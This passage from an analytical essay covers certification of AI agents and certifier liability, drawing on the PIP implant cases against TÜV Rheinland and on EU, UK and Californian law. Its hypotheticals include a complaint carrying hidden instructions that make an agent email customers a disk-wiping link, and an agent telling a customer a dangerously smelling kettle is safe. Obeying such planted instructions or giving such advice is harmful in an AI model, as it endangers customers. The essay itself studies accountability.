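The badge also doesn't show what the certificate covers. According to Limebear, certified companies may use the badge in their sales and marketing, where buyers are likely to see it before anything else. Omitting the scope does little harm on a kettle, but for an agent, the scope contains most of what a buyer needs to know. The president of Qcells' energy business said the company's certificate shows that cooperation between people and agents "can be safe and is ready for data center operations", which is a much broader description of the certificate than Slone's.

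Certifiers tend to describe certification more carefully than the companies they certify do. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety. Fewer people would misunderstand a vendor's badge if the vendor printed that statement beside it.

Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to be suspicious if the report mentions only "the agent". He also suggests asking for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Finally, he tells buyers to look at the evidence behind the sections on safety and harm to society, where he says documents alone can sometimes satisfy a requirement. AIUC's own list of controls includes outside tests for harmful and out-of-scope outputs, so this weakness doesn't affect the whole safety section.

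AIUC has proposed to the Board an assurance record that would answer most of these questions. The record could list the configuration and operating envelope, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of testing, open findings, the events that require reassessment, the person accountable, and the current status, such as approved, restricted or suspended. If every AIUC-1 badge linked to a public record like this, the retailer could check its own settings against it in a few minutes.

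### Rules for the assessors

Most recent American proposals concern who may assess AI companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that developers of the most advanced models should set up:

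- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord says it may later make sense to turn its steps into law. The companies already take some of these steps or had already promised to.

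Desai's main criticism is that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore keep the promise with a narrow, lenient examination instead of a thorough one. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on the assessors' work. Her firm would probably gain from such rules, because it already meets professional standards that newer competitors may not. But the gap is real, and an honest assessor could meet most of her requirements with little difficulty.

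Even with good assessors, the accord would barely help the retailer. It concerns the controls of companies that develop models, and those companies don't set the retailer's refund limit.

In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC announced a joint offering for AI systems and agents. It combines AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over data security. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) presents it to accountants as an aid for choosing AI tools.

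The combination addresses one of Zeltser's concerns, because the AICPA governs SOC 2, whereas no outside body backs AIUC's accreditation of auditors. But SOC 2 shares AIUC-1's payment problem. If the vendor still chooses and pays the accountant, professional rules have to outweigh the accountant's wish to keep a client.

The day before the White House signing, the Federation of American Scientists published *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), in which two researchers object that AI safety claims rest on companies' own evaluations or on "company-selected vendors". They propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, help fund them through fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit so that companies would not choose their own. Private firms would do the audits under government oversight. The researchers prefer this to having agencies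 do the work because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

Neutral assignment addresses the conflict of interest more directly than disclosure does, because an auditor that can't win repeat business by being lenient has much less reason to be lenient. But companies opt in, so those with the most to hide could stay out. Congress could address this by making participation compulsory for some systems. A June 2026 draft of the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* has a subtitle that includes independent verification, so lawmakers are at least considering the subject.

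The clearinghouse would also need control over the audit's scope. If the vendor chose which agent to audit, even a strict auditor's accurate report would cover only the vendor's best product. For a platform such as ElevenAgents, the clearinghouse should draw a random sample of customers' agents for the auditor to examine, much as UL's inspectors take kettles from the production line.

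## When courts hold a certifying body liable

The threat of a lawsuit from injured customers gives an auditor another reason to be careful, but suing a certification body is difficult. Thousands of women have sued the German certifier TÜV Rheinland over defective breast implants, and courts have reached opposite conclusions.

People disagree about whether a certification body should be liable when a product it certified, such as a kettle, gives its owner an electric shock. The owner bought the kettle from a shop and has never dealt with the certification body, whose contract is with the manufacturer. The certification body didn't design or make the kettle, and it may have charged a few thousand dollars for work that covers a million of them. If every injured owner could sue, it might owe far more than it earned. Yet the mark exists so that owners will trust the kettle, and they have no way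 to check the certification body's work.

### What the injured person has to prove

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the owner would usually sue for negligence. She would have to show that the certification body owed her a duty of care, that it breached this duty by working carelessly, that the breach caused her accident, and that she suffered a loss that the law compensates.

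The certification body will argue that it owes a duty of care only to the manufacturer that pays it, and the product's owner will reply that the body knew buyers would rely on its mark. Judges are generally more willing to find a duty to someone who was physically hurt than to someone who only lost money, such as a shop that had to recall its stock.

Whether there was a breach depends on what the certification body agreed to do. If it agreed to test three kettles and tested them properly, it wasn't careless just because a fourth was faulty. That kettle's owner has to show that a competent certifier would have done more.

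A claim can fail on causation even when the certification body was plainly careless. If an extra test would have caught the fault only 30% of the time, the owner can't show that the test would probably have prevented her accident. Causation is even harder to prove when the manufacturer cheated, because the certification body can argue that the manufacturer would have cheated on the extra test too.

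An owner who gets an electric shock from her kettle has clearly suffered a loss, but it is less clear what she has lost if the kettle has never hurt her and she only learns that it may be dangerous. German and French law organize these questions differently, but all of them came up in the implant cases.

### The fraud at PIP

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold silicone breast implants worldwide. The file behind its CE marking listed only one filling, a medical gel branded Nusil. A criminal investigation established that PIP had been using a different gel since October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court.

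The substitute was a much cheaper industrial silicone. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that PIP filled implants at random with either this silicone or the approved gel. A woman could find out which gel she had only by having her implants removed.

The French health products agency inspected the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010 and discovered the substitution. PIP was in liquidation by the end of the month. The French health ministry advised women to have the implants removed because the gel could cause inflammation and the implants might rupture early. About 30,000 women in France had PIP implants, according to *Responsabilité médicale et produits de santé défectueux* (2025), a legal commentary by the Observatoire des Contentieux du Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre on cases heard in Nanterre, near Paris. Verbruggen and van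 Leeuwen put the worldwide number in the hundreds of thousands.

French criminal courts convicted PIP's managers of fraud, but the company was bankrupt and couldn't pay compensation. Its insurance covered at most €3 million, or about €460 for each victim. Women therefore sued surgeons, clinics, the insurer, the French state and TÜV Rheinland.

### What TÜV Rheinland had agreed to check

TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body under the EU directive on medical devices. It had to audit PIP's quality system, examine the design file for the implants, and monitor PIP to make sure it kept to the approved system. The directive allowed TÜV to make unannounced visits and ask for tests. TÜV approved the quality system in 1997, renewed the approval three times, and certified the design of the silicone implants in March 2004.

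Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV made eight visits to PIP, all announced in advance, according to the EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). PIP's employees hid the drums of unapproved gel before inspections. Unannounced inspections, like those UL makes at kettle factories, would have been harder to prepare for.

TÜV Rheinland argues in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its role was to verify PIP's procedures, "not to test the final products", and notes that the criminal courts treated it as a victim of the fraud. Both points are true, but neither settles whether the company was careless, since it could have been a victim of a fraud that it ought to have noticed.

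### Elisabeth Schmitt's claim in Germany

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that if TÜV had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have seen that PIP wasn't using the approved gel.

A regional court dismissed Schmitt's claim in March 2013. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, the court found that the mere risk of a rupture wasn't harm, and that Schmitt hadn't shown her implants contained industrial silicone, although she could have had them tested after the operation. It also found that TÜV had no obligation to make unannounced visits or to examine the implants themselves.

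In January 2014 an appeal court ruled on broader grounds. Under German law, an outsider to a contract can sometimes claim if the contract was meant to protect her, or if the defendant broke a legal rule meant to protect people like her. The appeal court held that certification served only to let manufacturers sell their products, so TÜV wasn't acting for patients. It also said that including patients in the contract would extend TÜV's liability indefinitely. In any case, the judges thought regular announced visits were enough as long as nothing seemed suspicious.

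Schmitt appealed again, to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Her chances depended largely on the purpose of the EU directive, so the German judges asked the EU Court of Justice what that purpose was.

### The duty to be alert

In *Schmitt* (February 2017), the EU court held that a notified body has no general obligation to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But it does have "a duty to be alert". If it has evidence that a device may not comply with the directive, it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations, which can include suspending or withdrawing the certificate.

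TÜV's side argued for wide discretion, and the court agreed that notified bodies need some. But it reasoned that a notified body couldn't do its job if it were free to ignore evidence that a device was non-compliant.

The court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect the device's end users. This contradicted the German appeal court's view of what certification is for, but it didn't give Schmitt a right to damages. The directive has no rules on when a notified body must compensate patients. It requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but the court held that this requirement alone doesn't entitle patients to compensation.

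National law therefore decides when patients can recover. It must treat these claims no worse than similar domestic ones, and it must not make them practically impossible. EU product liability law is aimed at producers and doesn't prevent claims against notified bodies. Ireland asked the court to limit the effects of its ruling in time if it found notified bodies directly liable without restriction. The court replied that it had found no such liability.

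The ruling left the German judges to apply their own law to Schmitt's claim, but she could no longer argue that TÜV should have read PIP's invoices routinely. She now needed to show that TÜV had evidence that should have made it suspicious.

### The French rulings

By then French courts had already reached opposite conclusions. In November 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held that TÜV had failed in its duties of control and vigilance, and awarded 1,700 women a provisional €3,000 each, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. In a separate case, a Paris court found that the claimant had not proved that TÜV was at fault. The company stressed that this was the first French decision on the merits by professional judges. French commercial courts use lay judges from business.

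TÜV won its appeal against the Toulon judgment in July 2015. It had already paid the women €5.8 million, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* (2015), and they now faced having to repay it. In October 2018 the Cour de cassation overturned the 2015 ruling and ordered a new hearing, AP's *French Court Overturns Breast Implant Ruling* reported. Women who had joined the case at the start still had no final award.

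On 11 February 2021, in a different case, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). That comes to at least €39 million. The court's summary (Aix Cour d'appel, 2021) describes the decision as the first by an appeal court to hold TÜV liable.

The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), which reheard the original Toulon case, reached a similar result in May but found TÜV liable only from 1 September 2006 until April 2010. The period began when, in the court's view, the warning signs justified a surprise visit. Women who had been in the case from the start kept their €3,000, and those who asked for a second payment for anxiety received another €3,000. Women who joined on appeal received €6,000.

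All these sums were advances on final compensation. *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (Reuters, 2023) indicates what the final amounts might be. In February 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each, averaging €16,555.

### The gel that PIP didn't buy

Under *Schmitt*, the French judges needed evidence that should have alerted TÜV, and they found it in PIP's purchase orders. PIP's purchases of Nusil gel fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none. Yet that year it made about 20,000 silicone implants, as many as in the previous three years combined.

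Accounts conflict on how PIP falsified its records, which affects whether an auditor could have detected the fraud. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP falsified invoices to make it look as if it had bought the expected amount of medical gel. If so, even a careful auditor might have noticed nothing. But according to the Cour de cassation, criminal investigators found that PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but left its Nusil records unchanged. An auditor who compared those records with the number of implants would have seen that PIP was filling them with something else. The investigators' finding seems more reliable, because they had PIP's files and questioned the people involved.

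TÜV replied that auditors work by sampling, so they follow a few batches through the factory instead of adding up a whole year's purchases. It also argued that PIP bought seven other silicone gels from the same supplier, and that a proper comparison would have had to allow for old stock and cancelled orders. Nothing else, in its view, suggested a problem with the filling. From 2002 to 2007 the implants' cumulative rupture rate was around 0.04%, which TÜV said was average for silicone implants, and it rose only at the end of 2009.

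These arguments are reasonable for a moderate shortfall but much weaker for a year in which PIP bought no approved gel at all, unless it had a very large stock left over. That is unlikely, because PIP's purchasing had already been falling for two years. The auditors had told criminal investigators that checking raw material supplies was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit, and they had checked PIP's purchasing department between November 2004 and February 2009.

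There were other warning signs besides the gel. In the Paris case, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) refers to serious and repeated departures from the approved quality system in how PIP sterilised implants and handled complaints. On one visit, the auditors couldn't check PIP's complaints database. In the Nanterre case, the judges added that health authorities had distrusted breast implants for years. France had suspended sales of PIP's silicone implants from December 2000 to April 2001, and TÜV had dropped another PIP filling from its certificate in 2002 because of British concerns about it.

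TÜV objected that some of these facts concerned other products or had never reached it. The objection about other products has some force, because a problem with one kind of filling is weak evidence of fraud in another. The Nanterre judges used these facts as background to show that TÜV should have been more careful than usual, which seems fair.

### Auditors who were too close to the client

A French sister company of TÜV's notified body did most of the auditing, under a contract between the two. Its staff took part in every certification and surveillance audit and signed all but one of the final reports. The Paris judges found that these auditors had played down the problems they saw and recommended keeping the certificate.

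The French company had worked with PIP since 1997 and had grown steadily closer to it. It managed PIP's commercial relationship with the notified body and set the notified body's fee. TÜV argued that only the notified body decides whether to keep a certificate, so a subcontractor that merely recommends one can't be at fault. The Cour de cassation rejected this argument and upheld the French company's liability as well.

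Splitting the work also seems to have left gaps. The Paris judges thought that auditors who visited the factory without the design file might not have known which gel PIP was supposed to be using. TÜV argued that auditing a quality system and examining a design are separate tasks, and that its auditors didn't need the file. The directive does separate the tasks, but an auditor who doesn't know what a product should contain would struggle to notice a substituted material.

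### Would a surprise visit have exposed the fraud?

Besides proving a breach, the women had to show that proper work by TÜV would have made a difference. The French judges concluded that an unannounced visit would have exposed PIP, because its employees hid the drums only when they knew that auditors were coming and took no particular care with the paperwork for the industrial gel between audits. The Aix court added that TÜV could have asked Nusil's supplier how much gel it had delivered.

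A surprise visit in 2004 would very probably have exposed PIP's fraud. TÜV called that conclusion a bare assertion, and nobody can be certain what a different inspection would have found. But PIP was making tens of thousands of implants with an unapproved gel that it kept in drums on the premises, and French officials found the fraud within two days when they finally inspected the factory.

TÜV raised a further objection to the claims of women outside the EU, arguing that CE marking only lets a product circulate in Europe and that authorities elsewhere make their own decisions. The judges answered that the marking also inspires confidence abroad, and that PIP and its exclusive distributors treated it as a feature of the implants in their contracts. After the French agency's alert in 2010, authorities in Colombia, Brazil and Mexico issued their own warnings, stopped sales or advised distributors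 to stop. From this, the judges inferred that exports would have ended in 2006 if TÜV had acted then.

The courts did not ask each woman to prove that she had looked for the CE marking before her operation, and few patients would have done so. The marking mattered because distributors and health authorities relied on it. Requiring personal reliance would have defeated most of these claims, even though the marking kept the implants on sale.

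### Which losses counted

French judges accepted losses that the German regional court had rejected. A woman whose implants had never ruptured could recover damages for anxiety, because health authorities had told her to have regular check-ups or, in some countries, to have the implants removed. She didn't have to produce medical evidence of her distress.

The Paris court also awarded a separate sum because the fraud itself had violated the respect owed to the women's health. TÜV objected that some of the women had implants with the approved gel and would never be harmed by the unapproved one. The Cour de cassation upheld the award.

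The Nanterre court was more cautious in January 2024, treating the violation as part of the women's emotional suffering rather than as a separate loss. According to the Observatoire des Contentieux's commentary, this is understandable because a separate award looks partly like a punishment, and it was PIP that committed the fraud.

Distributors recovered purely financial losses too. J&D Aestheticals, a Romanian company that had sold the implants since 2008, received a provisional €3,000 for damage to its reputation. TÜV argued that PIP's fraud, not TÜV's audits, had caused this damage. The judges replied that J&D wouldn't have been selling PIP's implants in 2008 if TÜV had acted in 2006. French law makes such claims easier than common law usually does, because someone who isn't party to a contract can sue over any breach of it that causes them loss.

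### Where the French cases stand

On 25 May 2023, the Cour de cassation ruled on both major 2021 judgments. In each case it upheld the finding that TÜV and its French sister company had breached their duties, but it sent other questions to the appeal court in Lyon.

The questions mostly concern dates. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors could not have spotted the missing purchases before November 2004. Because of that contradiction, the Cour de cassation annulled the rest of the Aix ruling, including the order to compensate the women. The Paris court had started TÜV's liability too late, in September 2006, although it had itself found the purchase orders suspicious before then. The Cour de cassation annulled that part of the ruling only for one distributor, J&D Medicals, which can now argue for an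 earlier date.

TÜV's statement on these decisions accurately says that the court "quashed part or all" of the earlier judgments, but omits that the findings of breach survived in both cases. It does note that Lyon's judgments could go back to the Cour de cassation.

In January 2024 the Nanterre court ordered TÜV to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, most of them British, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros in breast implant scandal* (2024). The Observatoire counts 1,273 claimants. Some women lost because they had sent the court only an identity document, or because their implants were of another type or from outside the relevant period. Those who won usually had a card with their implants' batch and serial numbers. TÜV's lawyer criticised the ruling and recommended an appeal.

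The Cour de cassation ruled on this again on 31 January and 5 June 2024. In *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) summarise both rulings as holding that a certifier can be liable if it didn't make an unannounced inspection when the facts called for one and the inspection might have revealed the defect. French law on breach is therefore fairly settled, but how much TÜV will pay is still uncertain. The Nanterre award works out at about €16,500 for each successful claimant, close to the average in the Aix ruling of February 2023. If 46% of the 13,000 women in the big Aix case received that much, the same share as succeeded in Nanterre, TÜV would owe them nearly €100 million. This estimate is rough because the two groups may have very different injuries and paperwork.

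### Why Germany and France disagreed

| | German courts, 2013 and 2014 | French courts, 2021 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | TÜV owed patients nothing, according to the appeal court | An outsider can sue over a breach that harms her |
| Breach | Announced visits were enough, because nothing was suspicious | The purchase orders were suspicious, so TÜV should have investigated |
| Causation | Schmitt hadn't shown that she had the wrong gel | A surprise visit would have ended sales of all the silicone implants |
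| Loss | The risk of a rupture wasn't harm | Anxiety about that risk was harm |

The difference between German and French law explains the first row and much of the last. Liability in German law depends on whom a rule or contract was meant to protect, while in French law it depends on whether somebody was at fault and caused a loss. The ruling in *Schmitt* that notified bodies work to protect patients narrowed that gap.

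The difference in the second row comes more from the evidence. The German judges understood that TÜV had never inspected PIP's business records, so it could not have ignored anything in them. The French judges had the results of the criminal investigation, which showed that the auditors had inspected the purchasing department. Once TÜV had taken on that check, it had a duty to notice what any competent auditor would have seen. A German court with the French evidence might have reached a different conclusion on breach even in 2014.

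### The case for wider liability

When a manufacturer goes bankrupt, the injured person often bears the loss unless she can claim against the certifier. She is the least able to prevent the accident. The certifier can enter the factory, read the records and withdraw the certificate, and it can spread the cost of claims over all its clients through insurance and higher fees.

Liability also gives certifiers a reason to do checks they would otherwise skip. Suppose that each year one client in 5,000 commits a hidden fraud that causes €50 million of harm. The expected harm is €10,000 per client, so an extra day of auditing that costs €2,000 is worth doing if it catches more than a fifth of these frauds. A certifier that no victim can sue saves money by skipping the extra day, at least until its reputation suffers, but one that has to pay for the harm can expect to lose more than it saves.

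Reputation puts less pressure on certifiers than it might seem, because frauds like PIP's can stay hidden for years and the clients who choose a certifier aren't the people who get hurt.

### The case against

One objection to holding certifiers liable is that they may have to pay for someone else's fraud. The French courts held TÜV and its sister company jointly liable for all the harm during the relevant period. PIP had deceived its auditors, profited and then gone bankrupt, so the company that had overlooked the fraud was left to pay for it.

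Such claims could also drive certifiers from the market. The certifier in the example above has 1,000 clients that each pay €20,000 a year, so its annual revenue is €20 million. It could expect a €50 million claim, equal to two and a half years' revenue, about once every five years. If it had to cover all of these claims, it would need to raise its fees by half. Smaller certifiers might fail to find insurance and close. Manufacturers would then have fewer certifiers to choose from and face longer waits, and some useful products might never reach the market.

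Hindsight makes this worse, because odd invoices look like clues once everyone knows about the fraud. French courts disagreed even about when the country's health agency should have suspected a danger. An administrative court held the state liable because the agency had received data on a rise in ruptures in April 2009 and didn't act until December. But in another case, France's highest administrative court found that the agency had no reason to suspect a danger before December 2009. If a public regulator with national data on ruptures had no reason for suspicion until then, TÜV can fairly ask why a private auditor should have known in 2004.

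TÜV's auditors were looking at PIP's purchase orders and the regulator wasn't. A court can hold the auditors responsible for the evidence available to them without expecting them to see everything. These cases also show little sign that liability puts certifiers out of business. TÜV Rheinland was still operating ten years after the Toulon judgment, although its survival is weaker evidence about small certifiers than about large ones.

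A sensible compromise would make certifiers liable for ignoring evidence they had or should have collected, but limit what they pay. Lawmakers could cap the total, or make a careless certifier pay only a share of the loss when the manufacturer was dishonest. Either rule would leave some victims without full compensation unless a public fund or compulsory insurance covered the rest. Certifiers would still have a good reason to check products, and insurers could price the risk.

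When liability depends on the evidence a certifier has seen, the certifier can reduce its risk by looking at less. TÜV would have been in a stronger position in France if its auditors had never opened the purchasing files. For the refund agent, the closest equivalent is the record of refunds and tool calls. A certification body that receives this record every month and overlooks a run of $100 refunds to the same customer would be in much the same position as TÜV in 2004. If it had never asked for the record, it could say that nothing had seemed wrong. A certification scheme's rules should therefore specify which records the body must read and how often, so that failing to read them is a breach.

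## Who would answer when a certified AI deployment fails

Suppose a customer tells the refund agent that her new kettle smells of burning and asks for her money back. The agent refuses, tells her the smell is normal and suggests she keep using the kettle. Two days later it catches fire, burns her hand and ruins her kitchen. She can sue the kettle's maker, but she may also want compensation from whoever is responsible for the agent's advice. Four companies had a part in that advice: the developer that trained the model, the seller that built the agent and applied for its certificate, the retailer that runs the agent, and the certification body.

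### The new EU directive

Her claim would be easiest in the EU. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. Liability is strict, so a manufacturer must pay for the harm its defective product causes even if it took all reasonable care.

*AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, a guide to the EU's Product Liability Directive by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that software and AI systems, including their updates, now count as products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can consider whether the product continues to learn after its sale when deciding if it is defective. People can claim for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data.

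That list leaves out purely financial losses. A retailer whose agent pays out $5,000 by mistake has to rely on its contract with the seller. A job applicant can't use the directive to claim for a job she lost because of a screening agent's mistake, although the AI Act classifies that agent as high-risk. The burned customer may have a claim even though the refund agent isn't high-risk under the Act.

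Several companies can be liable for the same product, including the manufacturer of the finished product and the maker of a defective component that made it unsafe. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative can also be liable. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer.

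The customer must still prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the fire, which is hard for someone who has seen only a chat window. Once her claim looks plausible, the court can order the seller to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the seller disobeys, or if the agent breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such damage or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The seller can rebut any of these presumptions.

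A certificate isn't a defence to strict liability, but the records behind it can help. Langenbucher (2026) points out in *AI Gatekeepers* that outside assessments can give a company the documentation it needs to rebut a presumption. Breaking a condition of a private certificate wouldn't trigger the presumption that applies to breaches of mandatory requirements, because no law imposed the condition. The customer could still use the breach as evidence.

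### The three variants after an accident

If variant A gave the advice about the kettle and the court finds the agent defective, the seller is liable as the manufacturer. The model's developer is liable too if the model was a defective component. The developer would probably reply that any model sometimes misjudges a message, and that a company that uses one to handle complaints should send reports of danger to a person. The retailer changed nothing, so it isn't a manufacturer of the agent, but it may be liable under its contract with the customer or for ignoring earlier complaints.

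The certification body is more exposed to liability with variant A than with the other variants, because the agent was within the certificate's scope and every condition held. The customer would have to prove that the certification body was careless. One bad answer wouldn't prove that, because an agent can pass 6,000 trials and still fail occasionally. Stronger evidence would be that the laboratory never tested a message about a dangerous product, which any competent tester would expect a shop to receive.

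In Variant B, an attacker could hide instructions in a complaint that make the agent email 300 customers a link to a program that wipes their computers. The directive covers lost data, and the retailer has probably become a manufacturer by adding email. The seller may also be liable, depending on who controlled the change. It has a good defence if the retailer wrote its own email connector, but it would struggle to argue that the change was outside its control if it had offered email as an option on the settings page. The developer's model is unchanged, but customers could argue that a model so easily tricked is a defective component. The certification body can point out that its certificate forbade any means of sending information outside the chat.

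Suppose the fire happens with variant C, which the retailer fine-tuned on chats in which staff played down complaints to avoid paying refunds. The retailer is probably a manufacturer here too, but the court needs to know whether the fine-tuning caused the bad advice. Engineers could send the customer's message to variants A and C 1,000 times each. If C gives the dangerous answer 200 times and A never does, the fine-tuning is the cause.

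If both give it 200 times, the fault was already there when the laboratory tested the agent. The certification body shouldn't escape liability just because the retailer broke a condition that had nothing to do with the fault. Otherwise the certification body wouldn't be liable for any careless test if the retailer had kept its records for 11 months instead of 12. The comparison needs the original model, so somebody should keep a working copy after the developer retires it.

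| | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Liable if the model was a defective component | Liable only if the model was too easy to trick | Probably not liable, unless the original model had the same fault |
| Agent's seller | Strictly liable if the agent was defective | Liable if it supplied the email tool, probably not if the retailer built it | Probably not liable, unless it controlled the fine-tuning or the original agent had the same fault |
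| Retailer | Liable for its own carelessness or under its contract | Probably strictly liable, because it modified the agent | Probably strictly liable, because it modified the agent |
| Certification body | Liable if it tested carelessly | Probably not liable, unless it knew about the email tool and did nothing | Probably not liable, unless it should have found the fault before the fine-tuning |

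### Certification bodies under national law

Liability in the table's last row depends on fault because, as Langenbucher explains, a certification body isn't a manufacturer under the directive. An injured person has to rely on national law, which differs between countries. French courts found TÜV Rheinland at fault over the PIP implants, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in June 2017 that the company had fulfilled its duties. That court later accepted that injured people may have a non-contractual claim against a notified body, depending on the facts. A manufacturer that has paid compensation may also be able to recover some of it from the certification body.

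The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but Langenbucher notes that the Act doesn't make clear whether this insurance is for claims by the companies they assess or by injured people. She thinks it is more likely for claims by the companies, so victims can't count on it.

Langenbucher opposes making AI certifiers strictly liable. Terms such as "fairness" and "explainability" have no settled meaning, so a certifier can't predict which of its judgements a court will later call wrong. Insurance would be expensive, and nervous certifiers would demand unnecessary precautions. A certifier that couldn't tell honest clients from dishonest ones would charge both the same higher fee. She prefers rules that limit who may become a certifier, require certifiers to be independent, and make them publish their methods.

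This argument is convincing for a certificate of fairness but less so for a $100 refund limit. If a certification body confirms that the payment software rejects refunds above $100, and the software doesn't, nobody has to interpret a vague term to show that the certificate was wrong. The body could reasonably accept strict liability for a few statements of that kind and be liable for the rest only if it was careless.

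### A condition that most users ignore

The certification body's defence in variant B would be weaker if it knew that hardly anyone followed the condition. Suppose its inspections show that 90 out of 100 retailers use email despite the ban. It does nothing, the seller keeps using the mark, and one of those 90 retailers' agents sends the harmful link.

The certification body would argue that its statement about the agent it tested was true, and that the retailer chose to run a different one. Langenbucher describes an "expectations gap" for financial auditors, whom the public may expect to find every error even though their contracts and powers don't allow it. A certification body is in a similar position because it can't make a retailer switch off a tool. If it had to pay whenever someone ignored a condition, it would in effect be guaranteeing agents it had never tested.

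That is a good answer to a claim by the retailer, which could have read the certificate, but a poor one to a claim by the 300 customers, who had no say in the agent's settings. A limit on liability in the certification body's contract would not bind those customers. The body also knew that most of the agents sold under its mark were outside the scope of its certificate.

The "duty to be alert" that the EU court described in the implant litigation applies to notified bodies for medical devices, but a judge deciding whether a private certifier was negligent might find the reasoning persuasive. With little effort, the certifier could have warned the seller, tested the agent with email, published the 90% figure or suspended the certificate.

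The customers would still have to show that one of these steps would have prevented the harm. A retailer that needed the certificate for its insurance might have disconnected email within a day, but one that cared little about the mark would have carried on, and the claim against the certification body would then probably fail.

Under a fair rule, a certification body could rely on a condition against any user who broke it. The body could not use that condition to avoid liability to outsiders once it knew that most users were breaking it and had had time to act. If only five retailers in 100 used email in breach of the condition, the body could deal with them individually. The rule would also have to require yearly inspections, because otherwise certifiers could escape liability by not checking whether users complied.

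### The British statement on AI harms

English law helps an injured customer less than the directive does. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges, lawyers and industry experts, published a legal statement on who is liable when AI causes unintended harm. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) summarises the taskforce's conclusion that existing law is generally adequate without special rules for AI. An AI system isn't a legal person, so the court has to find a responsible human or company.

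The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes. A model's developer may exclude liability for how a customer deploys the model and make that customer responsible for testing and supervision. The certificate's conditions of use would therefore work mainly through contracts in England. If the seller copied them into its contract, a retailer running variant B would struggle to recover its losses from the seller.

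The burned customer isn't a party to those contracts, so she would have to sue for negligence. The court would ask whether the company had tested the agent, added safeguards and monitored it, and whether it could have foreseen the harm. A certificate would be useful evidence of testing, at least for variant A. The retailer couldn't easily disown the agent's statement that the smell was normal because, as the taskforce notes, organisations may be liable for AI output they communicate as their own.

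Strict liability is unlikely to help her. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers physical products, and the taskforce thinks standalone software probably falls outside it, though AI inside a smart fridge may be covered. She has to prove carelessness because the agent advised her through a chat window, but she might not have to if the same agent had given the same advice through a speaker in the kettle. It is hard to see why this difference should affect her claim for a burned hand.

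### Trading certification for legal protection

Some American lawmakers have considered reducing companies' liability for certified AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the best-known attempt. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have appointed private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If somebody sued over an injury or property damage, the defendant could avoid liability by showing that the AI had a valid certificate at the time, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

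This defence would have protected deployers as well as developers. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. The bill's only sanction for a careless certifier was losing its appointment.

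The bill would also have given sellers a strong reason to want certificates with a broad scope. The burned customer would have lost her case over variant A, but with variant C she could have argued that fine-tuning had ended the certification. Each certifier had to propose its own threshold for when an update required a new certificate. Sellers would have looked for a certifier with a generous threshold, because they could have defeated more claims if the certificate covered more configurations.

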